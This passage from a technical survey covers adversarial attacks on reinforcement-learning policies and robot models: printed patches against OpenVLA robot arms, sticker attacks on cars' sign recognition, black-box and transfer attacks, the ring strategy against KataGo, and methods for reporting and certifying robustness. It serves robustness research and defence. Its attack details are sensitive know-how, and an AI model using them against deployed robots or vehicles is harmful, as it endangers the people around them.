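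The time limit therefore offers undefended agents little protection. Reusing one perturbation across frames can even succeed where computing a new one for each frame fails. Tekgul and Marchal tested a defence called Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones and acts on the prediction if the real frame looks tampered with. In Pong at ε = 0.01, the defended agent kept its full score of 21 under FGSM but lost every point under one reused perturbation, probably because the earlier frames contained the same perturbation and so corrupted the prediction too.

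Atari games suit this kind of attack because one episode looks much like the next. Tekgul and Marchal expect some, but not all, of their reusable perturbations to work less well where future observations are harder to predict.

### Printed patches on robot arms

An attacker who can't tamper with the video feed has to change what the camera sees, usually by placing a printed pattern, called a patch, in view. A patch covers a small part of the image but can change those pixels completely, and it must keep working as the camera angle and lighting vary. Attackers therefore optimise it over many views, much as an attack on a noisy policy averages over the noise. Because patches fall outside a small ε-ball, a good PGD score is only weak evidence that a policy can resist them.

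Most recent patch tests use vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a publicly released model with seven billion parameters. Their attacker could use information from inside the model but saw only the beginning of an episode before finalizing the patch. With the printed patch in view, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

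Each rate comes from 50 trials, so on the first task the arm succeeded 36 times without the patch and 6 times with it. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But the experiment didn't include an ordinary printed picture the same size as the patch, so some of the drop may have come from putting an unfamiliar object in the workspace.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, included this control. Their attack, DURA, uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. They tested it mainly on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed. In the last two rows, the attacker had no access to the weights and could only query the model for its actions:

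| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Plain patch | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| DURA with the weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DURA without the weights | 100 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Rival attack without the weights | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 |

The first row shows how often the policy fails without an attack, so that a reader doesn't blame the attack for those failures. The second row shows how many more failures any patch causes, whatever its pattern. The pattern that the rival attack found had almost no effect. The attack's average failure rate of 42.3% is less than three points above the rate for a plain patch, and on the Long tasks its rate is seven points lower than the plain patch's.

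If f is the failure rate under attack and f₀ the rate with a plain patch, both as fractions, a fairer measure is

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

The score is the share of the remaining successes that the optimised pattern destroyed. DURA scores 100% with access to the weights and 77% without it, and the rival attack scores about 5%. On the Long tasks alone, DURA scores only 39% without access to the weights, although 80% of episodes failed.

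The missing control probably doesn't overturn the result on the real arm. For that, a plain patch would have to cause most of the 60-point drop, but in DURA's simulated tests it caused an average drop of 16 points. In simulated tests in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), random patches lowered the average success of five robot policies by 7 to 33 points. The optimised pattern therefore probably caused much of the drop on the real arm, but its exact share is unknown.

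Han, Yao and colleagues also put a printed patch in front of a real robot arm that was placing bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the patch caused the stops, since the arm could do the task without it. But an unoptimised patch might have had the same effect, and one demonstration isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

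The earlier physical tests by Pan and colleagues used a toy robot that had learned to drive around an enclosure without hitting anything. The attack succeeded at 55% of viewing angles when the patch was directly in front of the robot, and at 33% to 48% when it was to the left or right, above or below. The group's digital attacks had made a simulated driving agent fail almost completely, so attacks may be much less effective when delivered physically, although the two tests used different policies and measures of success.

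### A walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, chose a budget by measuring a real robot's errors. Their target was ANYmal, a four-legged robot, running a controller that had helped win a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. They compared the robot's estimate of its own orientation with measurements from a motion capture system. Even on flat indoor ground, the estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3°.

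They then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in simulation. It could add up to 3° of error to each orientation angle and send misleading speed and turning commands within a normal range. The training penalized abrupt changes, because real sensor errors don't jump back and forth between their limits. PGD perturbations often do, since signed steps push most values to the limits of the allowed range.

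The attack, designed for orientation errors of 3°, made the robot lose its balance on flat ground both in simulation and in reality, where a safety stop ended the run before the robot fell. When the researchers scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both. The simulator therefore predicted the physical outcome in both cases. These tests don't show that the robot can withstand every 2° attack, because one designed for that limit might succeed where the scaled-down attack failed.

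Ordinary tests had missed this kind of weakness. On a simpler controller, four standard tests with random pushes never made the simulated robot fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same maximum force made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it in simulation, and only three succeeded.

Return can be a poor measure of safety. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker for lowering the robot's own reward, it made the robot walk badly but never made it fall, because poor walking keeps incurring penalties, whereas a fall ends them. The attacker did make the robot fall when it was rewarded directly for causing falls. A tester who searches for the lowest return on such a task may therefore miss the most dangerous failures.

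The researchers made the controller more robust by continuing its training with the attacker active in 5% of simulated runs. New attackers using errors of up to 5° then failed to topple it, both in simulation and on the real robot, and its ability to follow commands barely changed.

### Traffic signs and the system around the network

Published attacks on traffic sign recognition have worked less well against commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that use stickers to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. They used four car models from major brands and tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute network and car. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. But one attack succeeded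 every time against a particular function of one system, so the low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

Part of the explanation is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability p, then

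chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the chance of hiding the sign is only 35%. Faking a sign gets easier, because the car has to make only one mistake. With p = 0.5, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of faking one. Real camera frames aren't independent, so these figures overstate the effect, but they show how the same memory can make signs harder to hide and easier to fake.

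This also affects white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on individual frames dropped to 6.6% or less once they accounted for the memory.

Sign recognition is a perception task, not a policy, but many policies are also part of a larger system. A robot may smooth its sensor readings, limit how quickly its joints can move, or stop when two sensors disagree. A PGD test of the network alone leaves out these safeguards, so it may overstate the danger. It may also understate the danger, as the fake signs show. Where possible, the tester should run the attack through the whole system.

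### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the target's weights can train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and use the resulting perturbations on the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested this approach on Atari agents in 2017, using FGSM. The attack was weaker when the substitute was trained with the same algorithm but from different random starting weights, and weaker still when the algorithm was different too. It still reduced the score significantly in most games.

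A second option is to estimate the gradient by querying the target. The attacker changes one input slightly, sees how the output changes, and repeats this for every input. A single frame of 84 × 84 pixels takes 14,112 queries, two per pixel. Pan and colleagues compared both approaches with FGSM on the real weights. The table gives the reward over the first 500 frames, with budgets of 0.05 for TORCS and 0.005 for the rest:

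| Task | No attack | With the weights | Substitute network | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 |
| Enduro (racing game) | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| TORCS | 571 | 6 | 45 | 12 |
| Hopper | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |

In four of the five tasks, losing access to the weights weakened the attack only slightly. In HalfCheetah, attacks computed on the substitute did more damage than attacks computed on the real weights, probably because a single FGSM step is a weak white-box attack. Doubling the budget nearly removed the difference.

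The attacker in these tests had a considerable advantage because they could train the substitutes in the target's own environment, which is easy for an Atari game but hard for a company's private robot. An earlier version of the same study (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who instead records the target's outputs for many observations and trains a substitute to imitate them.

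Estimating a gradient for every frame is too slow for a live attack, but an attacker can estimate gradients for a few frames and reuse the resulting perturbation on later ones. Pan and colleagues built one perturbation from 12 early frames in TORCS, estimating only the most important parts of each gradient. The attack took about 70,000 queries in total and reduced the agent's reward from 571 to 29.

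### Transfer between robot policies

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested transfer between larger models. They optimised a patch on one robot policy, FastWAM, and placed it in simulated scenes controlled by four others. They used no information from those four to design it. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which combine choosing actions with predicting how a scene will change. The other two are VLAs. The table shows success rates over 400 episodes:

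| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The patch worked about as well on the other four policies as on FastWAM, its source, and it did the most damage to π₀. Compared with a random patch, it caused a larger drop on all four than on FastWAM, because FastWAM was already sensitive to random patches.

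The choice of task mattered more than the choice of network. The patch cut the five policies' success rates to between 7% and 19% on the group of tasks that the researchers had used to design it, but only to between 44% and 80% on the Spatial tasks, which they had not used. The patch's position also mattered, with success rates ranging from 50% to 91% when it lay at a fixed spot on the table instead of next to an object that the robot had to handle. All five policies ran in the same simulated benchmark, so the results show that the patch transfers between networks, but not whether it transfers between environments.

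DURA's 86% failure rate without the weights came from querying the target directly, not from transferring a patch made on another model. The attacker made about 200,000 queries for each patch and received only the target's actions. In one comparison, cutting the number of queries to a sixteenth reduced the failure rate from 100% to 49%. A company that offers its model as an online service could limit or monitor queries on this scale, but not once a customer owns a working copy.

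### Published weights

For many robot policies, the attacker doesn't need any of these methods because the weights are public. Han, Yao and colleagues attacked two such models, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST. If a robot uses a public model unchanged, anyone who knows which model it runs can compute the gradients and carry out a white-box attack.

Developers usually fine-tune a public model on their own tasks and may keep the resulting weights private, but this may not protect the model much. In one of DURA's tests, the researchers made patches with a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tried them on versions fine-tuned for the simulated tasks, and every episode failed. Older attacks became less effective in the same test. Among those that, like DURA, needed only a target action, the best caused 86.6% of episodes to fail, down from 99.8% when it used a version trained on the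 simulated tasks.

A developer who builds on a public model should treat white-box access as a realistic threat, not just a convenient worst case for testing. If the model controls a robot, an attacker still has to get the perturbation to the camera, so the relevant white-box test uses patches or changes to the scene as well as perturbations within an ε-ball.

### Opponents that win by their behaviour

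An attacker with no access to the weights, the sensors or the scenery may still share an environment with the policy, as a driver does with self-driving cars or a player does with a Go program. The attacker can then act in ways that lead the policy into mistakes, even though everything the policy observes is true. Tekgul and Marchal describe these attacks as creating natural observations with adversarial effects.

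*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned to compete by playing against copies of themselves, which should have prepared them for a variety of opponents. The researchers froze each victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning, much as SA-RL trains its attackers. The opponent had no access to the victim's weights and trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had.

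In one game, the victim has to run past an opponent to reach a finish line. A normal opponent blocked it in 47% of episodes. The adversarial opponent won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the victim fell over, though it could easily have run past.

To check that the victim was reacting to what it saw, the researchers hid the opponent's position from it. The partly blinded victim beat the adversarial opponent almost every time, although it did worse against normal opponents. The adversarial opponent was therefore winning by influencing what the victim observed, much as a perturbation would, but without falsifying any observations.

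A policy can pass every PGD test and still lose to an adversarial opponent, because PGD only falsifies observations, while the opponent leaves them true and changes the transition probabilities. Even a certificate that no perturbation within ε can change any action applies only near the states it covers. It doesn't show whether the policy's actions are good when an opponent creates a situation that never came up in training.

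The problem isn't limited to games. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that searched for pedestrian movements that would make a self-driving car crash. A pedestrian could move this way without intending any harm.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a hard test for this kind of attack because the best programs are far stronger than any human and search ahead before each move. Small perturbations are also impossible, because the program receives the exact position of every stone and each point on the board is either occupied or empty.

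*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not compute its gradients. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Giving KataGo much more time to search made the attack less reliable, but the adversary still won most games.

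The adversary wins without playing Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, but only in a few per cent of games.

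KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. One alternated over several rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

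They then trained a new adversary against each defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of adversarial training | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the original adversary, so they would have passed a test that used only that one. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same with their humanoid robots. A victim retrained against one adversarial opponent learned to beat it, but a new opponent trained against the improved victim found another way to win. New attackers failed against the walking robot's controller after a single round of retraining, but they could only make limited changes to its sensor readings, its commands and the forces on its feet, whereas a Go opponent can play any legal move. Even so, most of the reliable new attacks on the defended Go programs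 were variations on the same ring strategy, which the defenders already knew about.

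## Reporting a result and bounding the worst case

A return measured under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. How informative that bound is depends on how hard the testers searched, so a report has to describe the search as well as the outcome. A lower bound requires a proof, and for most policies the available proofs leave a wide gap between the two bounds.

### What a report has to contain

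The threat model should give the budget in units that another laboratory can reproduce. For a simulated robot, this means reporting the standard deviation of every normalised value; for images, it means reporting the number of grey levels and whether the attack rounded the altered frames. The report should also give the loss, the number and size of the steps, the starting points and the restarts. "PGD, ε = 0.05" omits these details, although the choice of loss alone can determine whether a policy looks robust.

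Naming a published method isn't enough either, because its code can differ from the paper. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found an error in the SA-PPO code that made the noise in its Langevin search very small early in training. The search starts at the clean observation, where the gradient is zero, so with so little noise it barely moved. Later projects built on the same code and inherited the error. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's own library saves the policy's weights, the normalisation statistics and the exact training command. For each attack, it also saves the settings, the random seeds and the return of every episode, so a reader can compute any statistic the report leaves out.

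A report also needs the returns without an attack and under random noise. Zhang and colleagues published both in their 2021 study, along with results for five other attacks. These are their average returns in HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15:

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Lowest under any attack | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 109% |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 | 17% |
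| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 6,164 | 4,806 | 22% |

SA-PPO loses the smallest share of its return, but under attack it earns about 1,800 points less than the ATLA agent. A report that gave only percentages would rank SA-PPO above ATLA, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about performance. The noise column shows that the PPO agent loses 23% of its return even without an optimised attack. The lowest return comes from a learned attacker for SA-PPO and from Robust Sarsa (RS) for ATLA, so no single attack would have found both.

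### Changed actions and lost return

For policies with discrete actions, testers sometimes report the changed-action rate, the share of decisions in which the attack changes the action. It is quick to measure, but an attack can change many actions with little effect on the return, or change only a few and lower the return sharply.

In a hypothetical game of Pong with 1,500 decisions, each of the 21 points depends on one decision near the paddle. An attack that changes only those 21 decisions has a changed-action rate of 1.4% and turns a score of +21 into −21. Another attack that changes 900 decisions while the ball is far away has a rate of 60%, but the agent still wins every point.

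With continuous actions, almost any attack changes the action close to 100% of the time, so the rate means little. The size of the change is more informative but has the same weakness, as MAD's failure in Walker2d showed.

The rate of changed actions is still useful for diagnosing a failed attack. If many actions change but the return barely falls, the loss is probably steering the agent towards harmless alternatives. If few actions change, either the search failed or the policy's actions are hard to change.

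### Variation between training runs

Agents trained with identical settings but different random seeds can differ greatly in robustness, so a result for one agent is weak evidence about the training method. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents and 15 SA-PPO agents for each task, attacked them all, and compared the medians and quartiles. For each version of DDPG, they reported the median of 11 agents.

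Their 2021 study trained 21 agents per method and limited computation by testing in two stages. All 21 agents faced random noise, a critic attack, MAD and RS. Only the agent with the median result then faced 100 to 200 learned attackers, the test that required the most computation. However, the median agent under the first-stage attacks may not be the median under learned ones, and testing one agent doesn't measure the spread across agents. The report should therefore include the range or quartiles from the first-stage attacks.

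A tester should first find each agent's lowest return over all attackers and then take the median over agents, because averaging over attackers hides rare failures. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. An agent that failed catastrophically under the strongest attackers ranked above one with no such failures, by both the mean and the median over attackers.

### The bias in a minimum

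Taking the lowest of many measured returns creates a statistical problem. Suppose that every attacker is equally strong, and that the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 500/√50, or about 71. Some attackers will look stronger than they are by luck, and the minimum picks out the luckiest. With 2,328 attackers, the lowest average is expected to fall about 3.47 standard errors below the true value:

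3.47 × 500/√50 ≈ 245

The bias grows slowly with the number of attackers and shrinks with the number of episodes:

| Attackers | Expected bias, 50 episodes each | Expected bias, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −109 | −24 |
| 100 | −177 | −40 |
| 2,328 | −245 | −55 |

The bias is largest when the attackers are equally strong. If one attacker is far stronger than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and the bias almost disappears.

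The bias makes a policy look less robust than the search has shown. The reported number can also fall below the true worst-case return, so it may no longer be an upper bound. The tester can correct this with little extra computation by rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on fresh episodes and reporting only the new average. The new episodes played no part in the choice of attacker, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's mean return against it. With 1,000 fresh episodes in this example, the 95% confidence interval is about ±31 points.

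### A test with 2,328 attackers per agent

The largest search of this kind so far appears in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 study by the same three researchers. It covers eight training methods in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each method and task, the team trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS critics, and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The attacks alone took 33,168 CPU-hours.

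These are some of the returns in Walker2d at ε = 0.05, with the strongest attacker of each kind:

| Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| RADIAL with the SA-PPO penalty | 4,588 | 4,134 | 4,118 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

RaC-Radial, one of the team's own methods, raises the weight of the robustness penalty during training whenever the estimated damage from an attack exceeds a set limit.

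The SA-PPO agent had been trained for robustness and had passed a preliminary screening with 40 RS attackers, yet its return fell from 6,129 to 401. Even if all 2,328 attackers had been equally strong, the bias from taking the minimum would account for only about 230 points of the drop.

The figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes. This probably matters for the SA-PPO agent, because its returns under the strongest attacker have a standard deviation of 2,097. Suppose 85% of its episodes had a return of 400 and the other 15% had a return of 6,000. The standard deviation would be about 2,000 and the interquartile mean 400, but the ordinary mean would be 1,240. The worst-case return is defined as an expected value, so a report that uses interquartile means should also give ordinary means.

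For each method, the study also reports the agent that performed best under attack, not the median agent. The results therefore show what a method can achieve with careful tuning and selection, but a typical training run may do worse.

Few of the attackers seem to have found the SA-PPO agent's weakness. In their other paper, Andam and colleagues report the same returns for this agent and also average returns over only the strongest attackers, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). An agent trained with Advis, another of their methods, had a lowest return of 2,155. The SA-PPO agent's average was lower than the Advis agent's over the strongest 2% of attackers or any smaller share, but higher over larger shares.

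A small search can easily miss such a weakness. If 2% of attacker settings would expose it, the chance that 30 randomly chosen settings all miss it is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. With 150 settings, the chance is about 5%.

### Testing with less computing power

The 33,168 CPU-hours covered 24 agents, an average of 1,382 each. If a CPU-hour means one core running for one hour, a 64-core server could do the work for one agent in about 22 hours. These policies had only two layers of 64 units, and larger policies would take longer.

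A tester who can't afford this should probably start with RS. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the three kinds of attack had very different costs and results:

| Attack | CPU-hours per agent | Agents for which it found the lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| RS | 172 | 13 of 24 |
| SA-RL | 275 | 8 of 24 |
| PA-AD | 935 | 3 of 24 |

RS used an eighth of the computing time and produced the lowest return for more than half of the agents. Relying on it alone is risky, however, because another attack lowered the return by roughly 1,000 points more for three agents.

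Copying the strongest settings from a published attack doesn't work well. Andam and colleagues ran 432 PA-AD attackers against agents from six defences and picked out the strongest 5% of settings for each defence. These settings overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned against one may be weak against another.

Random search is a better way to save time. The same researchers drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for RS and compared the resulting attackers with those from the full grid. No random search beat the grid, but the larger ones came close to the grid's strongest attacks. They tested only one attack and one defence, so the evidence is limited.

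The report should say how many attackers the tester trained and with what range of settings. A plot of the lowest return found so far against the number of attackers also helps. If the curve is still falling at the end, the search stopped too early.

### Certified actions

A bound from the other side takes a certificate, in the simplest case a proof that the attacker can't change an action. For a DQN agent that prefers action a\* in state s, the certificate needs a proven upper bound u(a) for every other action a:

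Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ≤ u(a) for every ŝ in B(s)

If every u(a) is negative, a\* keeps the highest Q-value throughout the box, so the agent always chooses it.

Computing the exact maximum of the left-hand side is hard because of the network's nonlinear units. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Convex relaxation replaces the unit with a simpler set of input-output pairs that includes all of the real unit's. If the input can lie between −1 and 3, the relaxation allows any output between the ReLU's graph and a straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). At an input of 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.75. Maximizing over this larger set is much easier and gives an upper bound that holds for the real network. But the effect of the extra allowed outputs accumulates over the layers, and the bound can become too loose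 to prove anything.

The cheapest version, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Suppose that two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both equal an input x that the attacker can move between 0.4 and 0.6. The preferred action wins by a margin of 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1. This is just x − 0.1, which is never below 0.3, so no attack can change the action. Interval bound propagation forgets that the two units move together and computes

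3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1

It can't certify the action, even though the action is safe. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter relaxation that tracks such connections and takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

They reported the action certification rate, which is the share of decisions during the test episodes with a certificate. They trained SA-DQN in two ways. One estimates the worst perturbation with PGD, and the other bounds it with convex relaxation. At ε = 1/255, the results over 50 episodes were:

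| Game | Training | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | Relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | Relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | Relaxation | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | Relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

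The two Pong agents look identical under PGD, but only the second agent's score is supported by a proof. The first may be just as robust but have bounds too loose to prove it, or a stronger attack may beat it. In Freeway without an attack, the certified agent scores about four points less than the uncertified one.

The share of decisions that PGD changes is a lower bound on the share that an attacker can change, and the share without a certificate is an upper bound. For the second RoadRunner agent, the upper bound is 52.5%, though its score under attack shows no sign of weakness.

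### From actions to the return

If every action in an episode is certified, the return is certified too. The attacker can't change the first action, so the next state is the same as it would be without an attack. The same holds at every later step, so the attacked episode is identical to the clean one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the starting conditions tested, since nobody can test them all.

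A few uncertified decisions are enough to invalidate the proof. If n decisions each allow m possible actions, the tester has to follow up to mⁿ episodes to find the lowest return. (Zhang and colleagues print this as nᵐ.) At BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4%, an episode of 1,000 decisions would have 16 uncertified ones. With three possible actions for each, the tester would have to follow up to 43 million episodes, and the new paths would contain more uncertified decisions.

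For continuous actions, convex relaxation can bound how far an action moves but can't certify that it stays the same. To turn this into a bound on the return, we would need to know how the robot and its surroundings respond to slightly different actions, which is easy only in the simplest environments.

The theorem behind the MAD attack avoids this difficulty by assuming the worst about the environment. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* corrects an error in its constant and replaces the largest distance over all states with an average:

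loss of return ≤ 2 · max|R| / (1−γ)² · D

At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 20,000 · D times the largest reward, where D is the mean total variation distance between the policy's action distributions on the clean and attacked observations. D averages over the states that the unattacked policy visits, with less weight on later states. The correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000.

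No attack can reduce the return by more than 200R, where R is the largest reward. The corrected bound, like the original, is therefore informative only when D is below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. With D = 0.001, the loss is at most 20R, so an agent that earns 90R without an attack is guaranteed a return of at least 70R. With D = 0.005, the guaranteed return drops to −10R.

Few policies meet this condition. For a policy that samples one continuous action from a bell curve, D reaches 0.01 when the attack shifts the curve by about 2.5% of its standard deviation. For a DQN agent, the distance is 1 where the attack changes the action and 0 elsewhere, so D is roughly the fraction of actions the attack changes. The second BankHeist agent has no certificate for 1.6% of its actions. Using 0.016 for D in the formula gives a possible loss of 320R, which is worse than the trivial limit, although PGD lowered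 the agent's score by only 0.2%.

D must also come from a proven upper bound, such as one from convex relaxation. PGD and MAD underestimate D whenever they miss the worst perturbation, and the result is then no longer a certificate.

### Certified return through smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a bound on the return without analysing the network or the environment, but it requires changing the policy to add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observed value before every decision. The tester runs this smoothed policy without an attacker and records the share p of episodes in which the return reaches a chosen threshold.

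An attack on this policy only shifts the centre of the noise. Let B be the attacker's total budget, measured as the straight-line length of all perturbations in the episode taken together. Under any attack within B, the share of episodes that reach the threshold is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound works because two bell curves overlap heavily when their centres are close together relative to their width. It also holds for attackers who adapt to earlier events in the episode.

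If 990 of 1,000 noisy episodes reach the threshold, p is at least 0.983 with 95% confidence. The guaranteed share of episodes that reach the threshold under attack is then 87% for B = σ, 55% for B = 2σ and 19% for B = 3σ. If returns can't be negative, the expected return under attack for B = σ is at least 87% of the threshold.

B covers the whole episode, so an attacker who can change n values by ε at each of T time steps has a total budget of ε√(nT). For Hopper, with 11 values, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.075, this is about 7.9. Setting σ = B would add noise of almost eight standard deviations to every reading, and no robot could walk with that much. If the policy tolerates noise of 0.1, the same guarantee covers an ε of only about 0.001, roughly 80 times smaller than the usual 0.075. Smoothing is therefore more practical for short episodes with few inputs.

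### A model results statement

The following statement brings these elements together for a PPO policy in Hopper. All its numbers are illustrative.

> The test covers 15 policies trained with the same settings and different random seeds. The attacker knows the weights and tries to minimise the undiscounted return by changing each of the 11 normalised state values by up to ε = 0.075 standard deviations at every time step. The accompanying files contain the standard deviations, code, seeds, attack settings and individual episode returns. Without an attack, the policies have a median return of 3,200 (range 2,700 to 3,500). Uniform random noise with the same budget lowers the median to 2,900. PGD took 20 signed steps of ε/4 from a random start, with three restarts, and kept the point with the best loss. It was run twice on each policy, once with the MAD loss and once with an RS critic. The lower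 of the two returns has a median of 1,700 across policies (range 900 to 2,400). The policy with the median result was then tested against 150 RS attackers and 150 SA-RL attackers with randomly drawn settings. The lowest average return over 50 episodes was 1,140, from an SA-RL attacker. Over 1,000 new episodes with the same attacker, the average return was 1,260 (95% confidence interval 1,229 to 1,291), which is an estimated upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. There is no useful lower bound, because convex relaxation shows only that the mean total variation distance is at most 0.3, and the return bound needs a value below 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. The test does not cover larger budgets, changes to the policy's actions or changes to the robot's surroundings.
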